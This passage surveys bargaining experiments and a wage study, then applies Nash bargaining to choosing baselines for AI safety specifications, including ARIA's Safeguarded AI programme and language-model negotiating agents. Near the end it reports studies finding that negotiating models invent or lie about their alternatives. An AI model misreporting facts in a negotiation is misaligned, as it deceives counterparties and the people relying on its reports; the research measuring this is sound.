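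An equal-split rule needs something to divide equally, and its strength may come from different sources in different experiments. Equal splits at a loss were rare in Aberdeen, where players were anonymous and could communicate only through proposals. They were more common when players could chat, as in Paris and Tokyo, or sat face to face. Anbarci and Feltovich note that conversation could make equal splits less common, by letting the stronger player argue for a larger share, or more common, by making the players feel closer to each other.

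Experience changes behavior less than Binmore's early account suggests. It moved the Michigan groups away from equal gains, but in the 2013 experiment people still responded weakly to disagreement payoffs after 40 rounds in which those payoffs changed. Practice probably helps most when people face the same problem repeatedly and mistakes are costly. The 1998 game also suggests that practice can make people better at claiming money without making them better at reaching a deal.

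Expectations about equal splits, combined with uncertainty about the other player, explain the most results. An earlier version of Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 paper used a simple model based on focal points to explain its main results and why people agreed more often in unstructured bargaining. Explaining the refusals in ultimatum games and the equal splits at a loss also requires assuming that people care about fairness itself or about how they appear to others.

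### A check from Austrian wages

Workers and employers bargain over much larger sums than students do, and nobody tells them the total they are dividing. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) measured how higher unemployment benefits affect wages. Austria raised benefits in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001 for people in some earnings bands but not in others, by as much as 28 per cent in 1985. Jäger and colleagues compared wage growth among employed people in the two groups. Austrians who quit can claim benefits after four weeks, so the reforms improved workers' outside option.

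Wages rose by less than a cent for each extra dollar of benefits. The preferred estimates rule out a rise of more than 3 cents, even after two years.

The Nash formula predicts 24 to 48 cents. It makes the wage a weighted average of what the worker produces and the value of being out of work. Studies of how wages follow firms' productivity suggest a weight of about 0.1 on production, which leaves 0.9 for the value of being out of work. Workers who lose a job can expect to spend about 10.4 per cent of the following years on benefits, so an extra dollar directly adds 10.4 cents to that value. It also raises the wages they can expect in later jobs. If the rise in the wage is x, then

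x = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896x),

which gives x = 0.48. Allowing for periods with neither a job nor benefits reduces the prediction to 0.24.

Jäger and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Workers are unlikely to have misjudged their benefits, because Austrians in a 2006 survey expected 64 per cent of their pay on average, and actual recipients got 65 per cent. Slow wage adjustment is also unlikely, because wages barely responded even for people newly hired out of unemployment. The Nash formula could fit the result if workers had almost all the bargaining power, but wages would then follow productivity much more closely than they do. Collective bargaining is harder to rule out, because collective agreements cover about 95 per cent of Austrian workers. When they averaged the benefit changes across each firm's workforce, Jäger and colleagues estimated a wage rise of 3 to 7 cents and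 could rule out only rises above 16 cents.

Offers from other employers could also replace unemployment as the worker's alternative. But that would not explain why wages also rose much less than predicted for people who had just left unemployment and had no such offers.

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, had already offered an explanation based on credible threats. Once a worker and an employer have found each other, both would lose by starting again elsewhere, so the worker's credible threat is to hold out for a better offer and the employer's is to delay. Unemployment benefits then affect the wage only to the extent that something might end the talks against both parties' wishes. On this reading, the Austrian workers resemble the London students with a £2 option, and economists have been using the wrong payoff in the bargaining formula.

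The other possibility is that unemployment is the right disagreement payoff and people respond to it too weakly, as they do in the laboratory. The size of the gap makes this less likely. In unstructured bargaining in Aberdeen, disagreement payoffs had 67 per cent of the effect the formula implies. If the same were true of the value of being out of work, an extra dollar of benefits would still raise wages by 11 to 14 cents. For the increase to be only 3 cents, the effect would have to be about 27 per cent of what the formula implies, as in the Aberdeen demand game. But workers and employers can usually make another offer, which the students in that game could not.

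## Where a baseline enters an AI safety specification built from many preferences

Economists who study wages try to discover which no-agreement payoff workers and employers respond to. But someone who uses a bargaining formula to set rules for an AI system has to choose that payoff, because the people affected may never bargain with each other. The outcome they choose is called the baseline. The choice matters particularly for proposals to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, because a proof only shows that the system obeys the rules someone has written.

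### A model, a specification and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain the predictions are. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't. This guarantee holds as long as the world model is accurate. An output has to pass the verifier before it takes effect, so nobody needs to understand the AI system's inner workings.

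One of their examples is a system that screens requests to make DNA. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a poison, and accept sequences that are useful for health. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the risk of harmful use must stay below a set limit.

Somebody has to set that limit. A strict limit protects the public from pathogens but delays researchers and the patients waiting for their results. A proof that the system respects the limit is valid whether the limit is strict or lax, even if the specification ignores the patients.

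Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also expect formal specifications to make oversight easier, since regulators and the public can read them and dispute their assumptions. Parties who distrust each other can check for themselves the proof that a system meets an agreed specification, much as states have verified compliance with nuclear treaties, but they still have to agree on the specification.

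One way to write down such criteria is a societal risk curve, which sets how often accidents of each size may happen. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use these curves. But a curve that allows an accident with ten deaths once in a thousand years applies equally whether the dead are ten of the operator's shareholders or ten neighbours who gain nothing from the system.

### What the British programme has asked for

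The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59m. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered £3.4m for work on how society should govern such systems. It asked for tools to help representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and for "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances are irreconcilable.

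The call suggested two ways to use a bargaining solution. The first combines several parties' specifications, each listing states to reach and states to avoid, into a single score for everything the system might do. The second maps the best available trade-offs between the parties' goals, then finds the behaviour that the solution selects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website lists six teams funded for this part of the programme.

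The programme has since changed direction. It had planned to develop specialised machine-learning systems, but ARIA (2025) said it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that £18m moved from that work to tools for modelling and verification. The original plan also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does, but Ammann now considers a timely international consensus less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, Ammann has taken over from David Dalrymple as director, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

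In its revised thesis, ARIA still asks for bargaining solutions, including ones that work with incomplete information about people's preferences. The move to cybersecurity probably postpones the need for them, since almost everyone wants bug-free encryption software. Disagreements are more likely in the other areas ARIA hopes to reach, such as energy grids and clinical trials, where a rule that protects one group can leave another worse off.

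### Why a product needs a baseline and a sum does not

Suppose a designer has several candidate specifications, and the world model predicts the utilities, u₁ and u₂, that two stakeholders would get under each one. The simplest rule chooses the specification with the largest sum, u₁ + u₂. The Nash bargaining solution instead chooses the one with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the stakeholders' utilities at the baseline.

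Subtracting a baseline from the sum would change nothing, because

(u₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂) = (u₁ + u₂) − (d₁ + d₂),

and the last bracket is the same for every specification. With a product, the baseline can change the ranking. Compare a specification that gives the stakeholders 50 units each with one that gives them 65 and 35. Measured from zero, the products are 2,500 and 2,275, so the equal division wins. Measured from a baseline of 40 and 10, they are 400 and 625, so the unequal one wins.

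The sum doesn't need a baseline from which to measure gains, as the Nash solution does, but it lacks that solution's scale invariance. Doubling the numbers that represent one stakeholder's utility doubles that stakeholder's weight in the sum, so a designer who uses a sum must decide how one person's gain compares with another's.

Some proposals for aligning AI with several groups use Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities without subtracting anything. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests building it into reward modelling, the stage of training in which a model learns to score answers by how much people like them. This still requires a baseline, which is whatever outcome has a utility of zero. Suppose two groups rate answers from 1 to 10. An answer rated 9 and 2 has a product of 18 and beats one rated 4 by both groups, which has a product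 of 16. If the scale runs from 0 to 9 instead, every rating falls by one, the products become 8 and 9, and the second answer wins.

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) also covers Nash bargaining and warns that the results of such methods depend strongly on the chosen welfare function. The example above shows that the results can also depend on where the scale starts.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, imagine them negotiating, and work out what they would accept for their mutual benefit. The model still needs a baseline to do this, even if nobody has stated one, because a benefit is an improvement on some other outcome.

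A bargaining solution would normally help to choose the specification rather than serve as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to pursue more. In the 100-unit example, the solution could set guarantees of 65 units for one stakeholder and 35 for the other, and the verifier could check that the system delivers them. The verifier would not reveal a badly chosen baseline, because it checks only whether the guarantees are met.

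### An invented example with 100 units

Suppose a factory and a housing estate share a large battery, and an AI system could run it well enough to produce 100 units of benefit, each of which can go to either party. The table shows how two bargaining rules would divide these units under three baselines, with the factory's share first.

| Baseline | Nash solution | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
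| 40 / 10 | 65 / 35 | 50 / 50 |
| 60 / 10 | 75 / 25 | 60 / 40 |

Under the Nash solution, each party gains 25 units over its baseline in the second row and 15 in the third. Deal-me-out gives an equal split in every row except the third. Maximising a plain sum doesn't favour any of these divisions, because they all add up to 100. If the estate valued each unit 1 per cent more than the factory did, maximising the sum would mean giving the estate everything.

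The battery and the AI system are the same in all three rows, yet the estate's share under the Nash solution falls from 50 to 25.

Strategic theory supports using deal-me-out when a party can get its no-agreement payoff only by choosing to leave. A designer who follows that theory must therefore decide what the baseline represents as well as how large it is. The factory's 40 units might be what it could get by leaving, or what it would receive automatically if the parties failed to agree.

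### The baseline as a veto

Under both rules, no stakeholder gets less than its baseline, so every stakeholder can veto a specification that would leave it worse off than the outcome chosen as the baseline.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested such a veto with language models that represented three groups. Ali told each model to win as many points as possible for its group. One representative could ask for a plan, a second decided which plan to propose, and all three voted on it. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed when the vote had to be unanimous, and both benefited everyone. The veto prevented losses, but it usually left the groups with their fallback payoffs. A group with a poor fallback would suffer most when no plan passed.

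Many of the missed agreements in Ali's later games resulted from poor offers. The representatives, now played by a Qwen model, approved all 37 offers that helped every group and voted against every offer that would have cost their own group points. When the proposer could see how many groups gained under each plan, mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games. A designer who calculates the bargaining solution directly avoids poor offers, but the calculation can't help if the baselines are too generous. With baselines of 60 and 50 in the battery example, no division of 100 units would satisfy both parties.

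### Five candidates for the baseline

If the baseline is no deployment and nothing else can run the battery, the battery stands idle and both parties start from zero. A no-deployment baseline generally favours whichever party can best do without the system, and it looks neutral here only because neither party has an alternative. Patients who depend on a medical AI system for a diagnosis would fare very badly without it, while an insurer would only lose some savings, so the baseline strengthens the insurer's bargaining position. An operator can also manipulate this baseline by dismantling the old service before the talks, so that users have nothing to return to.

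A specification can also use non-deployment as a baseline. Ammann's example is a limit on the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Suppose a power grid has a 5 per cent chance of a major blackout each year without an AI system and a 3 per cent chance with it. A rule against adding to the risk would allow the system, but an absolute limit of 1 per cent would forbid it and leave the risk at 5 per cent. The relative rule also has to specify whose risk it compares, because the average risk could fall while the risk to one village rises.

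Researchers use a similar baseline when they treat the tasks in a model's training as bargainers. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a version in which the disagreement point is zero, meaning the model's parameters don't change.

Using current practice as the baseline gives a different result if someone already runs the battery by hand. Suppose the factory gets 40 units from the present schedule and the estate gets 10. The Nash solution then gives them 65 and 35, preserving the factory's lead of 30 units whether or not the schedule was fair. This baseline favours those who do well at present and gives them a reason to take more before anyone records it. If the factory could increase its use at the estate's expense and change the baseline to 45 and 5, it would receive 70 units instead of 65. Using records from before the parties knew about the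 negotiation would make this harder.

The parties could instead compare an agreement with what each would achieve by acting alone. This baseline favours those with money, skills and equipment, or, in negotiations over advanced AI, those who could build powerful systems themselves. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind to balance several training objectives, setting the disagreement point at the result of competition between them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines the disagreement alternative for people as the outside options they resort to when their group can't agree.

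A baseline defined by what each party would get by acting alone is especially easy to manipulate, because a party can invest in an alternative that it never intends to use. Suppose the factory could buy equipment that raises its baseline from 40 units to 60, at a cost equivalent to 8 units. Its Nash share would rise from 65 to 75, leaving it 2 units better off even if it never used the equipment. Deal-me-out would also raise the factory's share by 10 units, but the share would not change if the equipment raised the baseline only to 50. The Nash solution also rewards threats. If the factory had raised its baseline to 60 and could reduce what the estate would get alone from 10 units to zero, its Nash share would rise from 75 to 80. Deal-me-out would leave the division at 60 and 40.

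A legal default is what a court, regulator or statute would impose if the parties didn't agree. For example, if a regulator guaranteed the factory 20 units and the estate 30, the Nash solution would give them 45 and 55. This baseline favours people whom the law already protects and offers little to those without legal standing, such as future generations. Parties can try to change it by lobbying, or by moving the project to a country whose rules suit them better. Its advantages are that outsiders can read it and that it takes effect without anyone having to carry out a threat.

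The last candidate is a lottery in which each party gets its favourite outcome with a probability equal to its weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) call this the random dictator point in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. With equal weights, the factory and the estate each have an even chance of all 100 units, so both have an expected baseline of 50 and nothing is left to bargain over. The lottery leaves more to bargain over when a good compromise exists. If each party's favourite outcome is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both, the compromise gives each party 0.2 more than the 0.5 it expects from the lottery.

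A lottery favours parties with large weights and parties whose favourite outcomes are bad for the others. Suppose one party slightly prefers a plan worth nothing to the other party over a plan worth 40 to the other party. Naming the worthless plan as its favourite, rather than the plan worth 40, lowers the other party's baseline by 20. A party could also try to register twice. If the factory's managers and owners counted as separate stakeholders with equal weight, the chance that the factory's side won the lottery would rise from a half to two-thirds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of the Nash formula raises each party's gain to the power of its weight, so splitting a party changes nothing if the two halves also split its weight, but someone still has to prevent each half from claiming a full weight.

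### Choosing a baseline when nobody is bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt asked how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. They treated the theories as bargainers and weighted each one by the person's degree of belief in it. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so no fact about the world determines what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore judged possible disagreement points by whether they led to sensible decisions. Designers who combine preferences for a specification are in a similar position if the stakeholders never actually negotiate.

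Besides the lottery and doing nothing, they considered the anti-utopia point, which gives each theory the worst result it could get from any available option. One of their examples shows a weakness of this baseline. A man who awards charitable grants is undecided between a theory on which all sentient creatures count and one on which only humans do. The table shows each application's value under each theory.

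| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Disease eradication is better than the migraine research on both theories, so nobody would choose the migraine research, but including it can still change which application wins. Suppose the two theories have equal weight. Without the migraine application, the worst result is 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second. The products of the gains over these results are 45 for disease eradication and zero for the other two applications, so disease eradication wins. With the migraine application, the first theory's worst result drops to −50. Cash then scores 60 × 10 = 600 and disease eradication 65 × 9 = 585, so the money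 goes to poor communities instead.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by taking the worst results only from options that no other option beats on both theories. This excludes the migraine research, but it doesn't stop a more careful manipulator. An application worth −50 on the first theory and 10.1 on the second would still count, because no other application does as well on the second theory, and it would have the same effect on the baseline as the migraine research. In negotiations over a specification, a party could manipulate the baseline by proposing a plan slightly better for itself and disastrous for someone else.

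A group with most of the weight can still lose if the baseline is bad enough for it. Suppose a group with 99 per cent of the weight slightly prefers specification A, and a group with 1 per cent prefers B and would do as well at the baseline as under A. By Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, B wins outright if the larger group would lose more than 99 times as much by falling from B to the baseline as by moving from A to B. For example, if the baseline were no deployment of a medical system, and most people needed an agreement because their lives depended on the system, a tiny group that could easily do without it could choose the terms.

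Designers must also decide whether to set one baseline for the whole specification or a separate one for each clause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who faces two decisions and gives equal credence to two moral theories. Under each theory, a different decision matters a great deal and the other only slightly. If the person applies the Nash solution to each decision separately, with the anti-utopia point as the baseline, they settle each by a coin toss, and the average result is zero under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If they consider the decisions together, they can follow each theory on the decision that matters most under it, and the result is 9 under both. Negotiating clause by clause would also lose such trades, but a single negotiation over everything an AI system might affect would be impractical.

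Partly because of this problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a weighted sum to the Nash solution. That preference carries over to AI specifications only if designers can defensibly compare one group's gains with another's. Some common methods of comparison bring back a problem the sum was supposed to avoid. For instance, if designers scale each group's utilities by the distance between its best and worst options, adding a terrible option nobody would choose can again change the result.

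## What the experiments imply for choosing the baseline

The experimenters studied how people divide money and drew no conclusions about AI specifications. Any advice about baselines based on their results is therefore an inference, and some of these inferences are much better supported than others.

### How much weight the baseline deserves

With a baseline of 40 units for the factory and 10 for the estate, the Nash solution divides the battery's 100 units into 65 and 35. People bargaining for themselves would probably stay closer to an equal split. If they responded to the baselines half as strongly as the Nash solution does, the factory would get 57.5 units and the estate 42.5. The factory would then gain 17.5 units over its baseline and the estate 32.5, whereas the Nash solution gives each a gain of 25.

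The responsiveness of one half is a round figure. In Aberdeen, responsiveness among pairs without dominant power was 0.27 in the demand game and 0.67 in unstructured bargaining. Those values would give the factory about 54 and 60 units respectively. Both are below the 65 units it gets under the Nash division, so a designer can't defend that division to the estate by saying that the estate would have agreed to the same terms in a negotiation.

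A defender of the Nash solution could answer that people fall short of it partly because they don't know what the other side will do. A computer can calculate the solution without that uncertainty, so a designer who copied people's agreements would also copy the effects of their uncertainty. This is a good answer to the figure of 0.27 but a weaker one to 0.67, because the players in that case could exchange proposals for two minutes. The experiments remove one argument for giving the factory 65, but they don't show that 57.5 is the right share, and a designer can still argue for 65 from the conditions that Nash set.

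A formula that included the weaker response would also need a safeguard against giving a party less than its baseline. With a responsiveness of one half and a baseline of 10 units for the estate, the factory would get less than its baseline whenever that baseline was above about 63 units. If the factory's baseline were 70, for example, the formula would give it 65, and it would do better by refusing.

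A more basic objection is that choosing a baseline isn't much of a problem. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which considers using the product of gains to combine several groups' preferences, accepts that gains depend on the disagreement point. But it does not treat specifying that point as a significant assumption, because valuing "a sort of null action" is much like valuing any other action.

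Misjudging one plan that was never close to winning usually doesn't change which plan is chosen, but overstating the factory's baseline by 10 units gives the factory 5 units too many, even if the designer has valued everything else accurately. Two designers could also agree on the value of every outcome and still disagree about which one is the null action.

### What would end the talks

Binmore and colleagues offered their 1986 models as a guide for economists who use the Nash solution. Their advice to look at why the parties want to settle also applies to designers, who can ask what would happen if nobody ever gave way.

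Suppose the battery's present schedule, worth 40 units to the factory and 10 to the estate, continues while they argue, but a regulator might step in at any time and impose a division worth 20 to the factory and 30 to the estate. If both parties refused every proposal, the schedule would continue until the regulator acted. The baseline, by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, is a weighted average of the two outcomes, with more weight on the regulator's division the sooner the regulator is likely to act.

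| If nobody gives way | Baseline | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| The present schedule continues forever | 40 / 10 | 65 / 35 |
| The schedule continues until a regulator acts, and the two outcomes have equal weight | 30 / 20 | 55 / 45 |
| A regulator acts almost at once | 20 / 30 | 45 / 55 |
| The battery stands idle | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |

The factory's share ranges from 45 to 65 units. The table leaves out what the factory could get by walking away, because the factory gets that payoff only if it decides to leave.

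If a designer only combines survey answers, there may be no talks to end. But many specifications would come out of an official process, which usually has a default outcome if the parties don't agree. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulates negotiations of this kind. In one, a financial regulator brings together four stakeholders, including a bank and a public-interest group, to discuss limits on trading. In another, an electricity authority negotiates with manufacturers, data centres and others over whose power to cut first in an emergency. If they don't agree within 15 turns, the authority decides. A data centre can't escape power cuts by leaving the talks, so the authority's likely decision is a better baseline than anything the data centre could get by leaving.

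That decision may depend on what the AI system makes possible. In a theory of bargaining among many parties, Sákovics and a co-author let the disagreement point vary with the set of feasible outcomes, because they argue that an agreement reflects how the parties' conflict would otherwise end. If a regulator would always divide the battery's benefits in the same proportions, a better AI system would raise the baseline as well as the total, and a baseline that designers recorded before the improvement would be out of date.

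Where no process exists at all, the question has no factual answer, and the designer must defend the baseline on moral grounds.

### Outside options as minimum payoffs

Under the credibility argument, an alternative that a party gets only by leaving is a floor, the least that party should receive, rather than the baseline for measuring gains. A designer can therefore set the baseline and the floors separately, then choose the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the baseline, among those that give every party at least its floor.

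For example, a baseline of 30 for the factory and 10 for the other party gives the factory 60 units. If the factory could get 55 by leaving, its share would stay at 60. If it could get 65, its share would rise to 65. A designer who entered those outside options as the factory's baseline would instead give it 72.5 units in the first case and 77.5 in the second.

Disagreement payoffs and outside options are easy to confuse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses a price-bargaining game in which a player can accept an offer, refuse it or trade with someone else for no gain. The paper says the last choice provides a "credible disagreement point". In strategic theory, however, this option only sets a floor of zero on the player's gain, because a threat to leave for no gain is credible only against a price that would mean a loss.

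One of the games that Ali ran with language models shows how floors can affect bargaining among three groups. The groups' fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42 points, and there were three plans besides the fallback.

| Plan | Payoffs | Total | Product of payoffs | Every group gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 / 58 / 60 | 169 | 177,480 | Yes |
| Offered by the first group | 77 / 33 / 71 | 181 | 180,411 | No |
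| Not offered | 57 / 47 / 50 | 154 | 133,950 | Yes |

A designer who maximised the total or the product of the payoffs would choose the middle row, under which the second group loses 9 points. With the fallbacks as floors, both rules select the plan the second group requested. In the game, the second group's representative vetoed the offer, and everyone received their fallback. A floor can therefore save an agreement that a veto would lose, because it removes harmful plans before anyone chooses. Ali's fallbacks were true disagreement payoffs, so a designer could also have used them as the baseline for the Nash solution, which would have selected the same plan.

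The main weakness of floors is that they can leave a strong party with nothing to gain. If the factory can get 60 units elsewhere and exactly 60 under the specification, it has no reason to stay, and slightly underestimating its alternative would make it leave. The party with the best alternative may also be the one whose participation matters most, such as a company able to build a powerful AI system alone.

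Adding a margin for error to the offer deals with much of this problem. Suppose the factory's alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 55 to 65 units, and the estate gets 10 if the factory leaves. The factory would accept an offer of 60 half the time, giving the estate 25 on average. It would always accept 65, giving the estate 35, so the estate should offer the extra 5 units. That is also more than the 25 the estate would get under the Nash solution with a baseline of 60 for the factory and 10 for the estate.

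### Alternatives worth more than an equal share

In the Aberdeen demand game, players responded far more to disagreement payoffs when one of them could get more than half the cake without a deal. A designer without time to investigate everyone's alternatives should therefore start with any party that might do better alone than under an equal split. The factory would be about as willing to accept 50 units if its alternative were worth 20 as if it were worth 40, but it would lose by accepting if its alternative were worth 60.

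This advice is about what parties will accept. Anyone using the Nash solution still has to get every baseline right, because the solution responds as much to changes in small baselines as to changes in large ones.

The results from Paris and Tokyo seem to count against a sharp threshold at an equal share. In one of the games played there, just over half the agreements gave the favoured player less than they could have got by quitting. But accepting equal earnings in that game cost a player in Paris only 80 cents. A company would lose far more, and its directors would have to explain the loss to shareholders. No experiment described so far tests whether institutions are less willing than students to accept equality at a loss, but a designer would be unwise to rely on institutions to be generous.

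An equal share is also smaller with more parties. If ten stakeholders divide 100 units equally, anyone with an alternative worth more than 10 units loses. Strong alternatives may therefore be more common in negotiations over AI specifications than they were in Aberdeen.

More parties also make the Nash solution more sensitive to each party's own baseline. When n risk-neutral parties divide a total of M units, they again gain equally, so party i receives

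xᵢ = dᵢ + (M − D)/n,

where D is the sum of all the baselines. An extra unit of a party's own baseline raises its share by 1 − 1/n. This is half a unit with two parties and nine-tenths of a unit with ten. A party that exaggerates its baseline by 10 units gains 9, and each of the other nine loses only 1, so none of them has much reason to challenge the claim. Two-party experiments can't show whether people would let baselines count for this much.

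Parties can also leave in groups. Suppose three parties share 100 units, and any two of them could get 80 by leaving together. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair would need at least 80. These three requirements add up to 240 but count each party twice, so the total would have to be at least 120. No division of 100 units can satisfy them all, so the designer would have to decide which pair gets less than 80.

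### Observed bargains and justified ones

Even a perfect forecast of what people would agree to would not show what they ought to receive. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows people's revealed preferences (those their choices show) from AI that follows their ideal preferences, interests or values. A bargain is at most evidence of revealed preferences, and people in a weak position may accept terms they consider unjust.

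Suppose the factory gets 40 units from the present schedule because it took over hours of battery use that belonged to the estate. The Nash solution then gives it 65 units, 15 more than half, and a responsiveness of one half reduces that advantage to 7.5. The smaller advantage is still unfair. If the factory had instead paid for the battery, 65 units might be too few. The designer needs to know how the parties got their baselines, which the bargaining formula does not include.

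Asking people what they consider fair would be of limited help in choosing a baseline, because the Michigan students' judgments of fairness followed the divisions they had learned to play. Evidence about bargains is more useful for predicting which parties will resist a specification, which matters because a specification that people refuse to accept won't protect anyone.

The evidence also comes mostly from students dividing small, certain sums of money, whereas institutions negotiating over an AI system would often be trading risks. For the battery, a stricter temperature limit might halve the estate's chance of a fire but cause more power cuts at the factory. Professional negotiators might exploit a good baseline more fully than students do, or they might be more cautious because they would be held responsible for a failure. The Austrian wage study involved much larger stakes, but it can't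 settle whether the students' results carry over, because unemployment may not have been the right disagreement payoff.

An equal split of risks is also hard to define. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) lists scale invariance among Nash's conditions, but an equal division does not satisfy it. If a designer doubles the numbers that represent the estate's utility, equalising utilities gives the factory about 67 units of benefit and the estate 33. The units in the original example were comparable only because the example was invented that way. For a real AI system, the designer would have to decide how many hours without power are as bad as a 1 per cent chance of fire.

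This problem affects the four pieces of advice differently. Claims that people stay close to half, or that baselines matter most above an equal share, make sense only if the parties' benefits have a common unit. Floors don't need one, because each party compares the specification only with its own alternative. A designer can also ask what would happen if the talks failed without needing a common unit. The advice about floors and about how talks end is therefore easier to apply to AI specifications, although the experiments support it less directly than they support the finding that people under-respond to disagreement payoffs.

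### When language models do the bargaining

Stakeholders might send AI agents to negotiate for them. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to make deals with suppliers. If agents represented the factory and the estate, the result would depend on how language models respond to alternatives, and they may respond differently from people.

The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Rationalis* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), in which four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human pairs in an earlier study of the same negotiation typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. Shah and colleagues strengthened either the buyer's or the seller's position by changing that side's alternative to a deal and the time pressure on it. The table gives the median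 prices when the models also had information about the house and its neighbourhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Strong buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

A strong buyer should pay less than a buyer facing a strong seller. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved that way, and GPT-o4-mini's moved the opposite way by $8,700. People usually respond too weakly to their alternatives and settle near the middle of the range, but these models often settled at one end regardless of which side was stronger. Because the alternative and the time pressure changed together, the effect of the alternative alone can't be determined from the prices. Far more capable models have since replaced these four, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

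More capable models are better at refusing deals that would leave them worse off. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models acting as a buyer and a seller. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest in none. Ali's representatives were just as reliable, but they saw the offer and their fallback side by side before voting. Automatically checking each offer against each party's floor would be an easy precaution for weaker agents.

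In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used several screening tests to narrow 326 candidates to 13, including one that checked whether models would walk away when no deal could beat both sides' alternatives. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of business students achieved 87 per cent of the largest possible joint gain over their alternatives, and pairs of GPT-5 agents 96 per cent.

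Models that are good at creating joint gains don't necessarily divide them evenly. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models reached agreements easily, but only about 8 per cent of the results for GPT-5.4 and a Claude model were both efficient and fairly even. Liang and Xu found that when a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. In the battery example, a baseline would have to change by 60 units to shift the Nash division by 30 points, the gap between OpenAI's models and Alibaba's. The stakeholders' choice of supplier could therefore matter as much as the designer's choice of baseline.

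Agents may also misreport their alternatives. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-o4-mini invented an alternative in 7 per cent of its conversations, compared with 3 per cent for people. Zhu and colleagues measured lying more broadly and found rates of about 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent would gain from any exaggeration if the designer used reported alternatives as baselines, but only from a large one if the designer used them as floors.

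Other comparisons with people are mixed. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people. But in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, models without instructions to cooperate succeeded 50 to 60 per cent less often than people had in past studies. In the ultimatum games in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), a BFI research brief from the University of Chicago, models sometimes gave away more than half the money. Gu's later replication, *Is AI Becoming More Human*, found that five consumer models offered 30 to 47 per cent, much as people do. A refusal in the Chicago games left both sides with nothing, so those games can't show how models respond to a better alternative.

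People may also treat an agent differently from the person it represents. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people bargained over 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent, and they offered less to the agent. When the agent's earnings could benefit another participant, people became more willing to accept its unfair offers, but their own offers were not significantly more generous. An estate that sent an agent to negotiate with the factory's human managers might therefore get a worse offer than its residents would get in person, even if the managers knew whom the agent represented.

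None of these experiments gives a figure for responsiveness that can be compared with the human estimates. Researchers could get one by giving models the randomly drawn disagreement payoffs that Anbarci and Feltovich gave their players. If models responded as much as theory predicts and people responded half as much, the estate would lose 7.5 units by sending an agent to negotiate with the factory's agent, even if both agents were honest and equally skilled.
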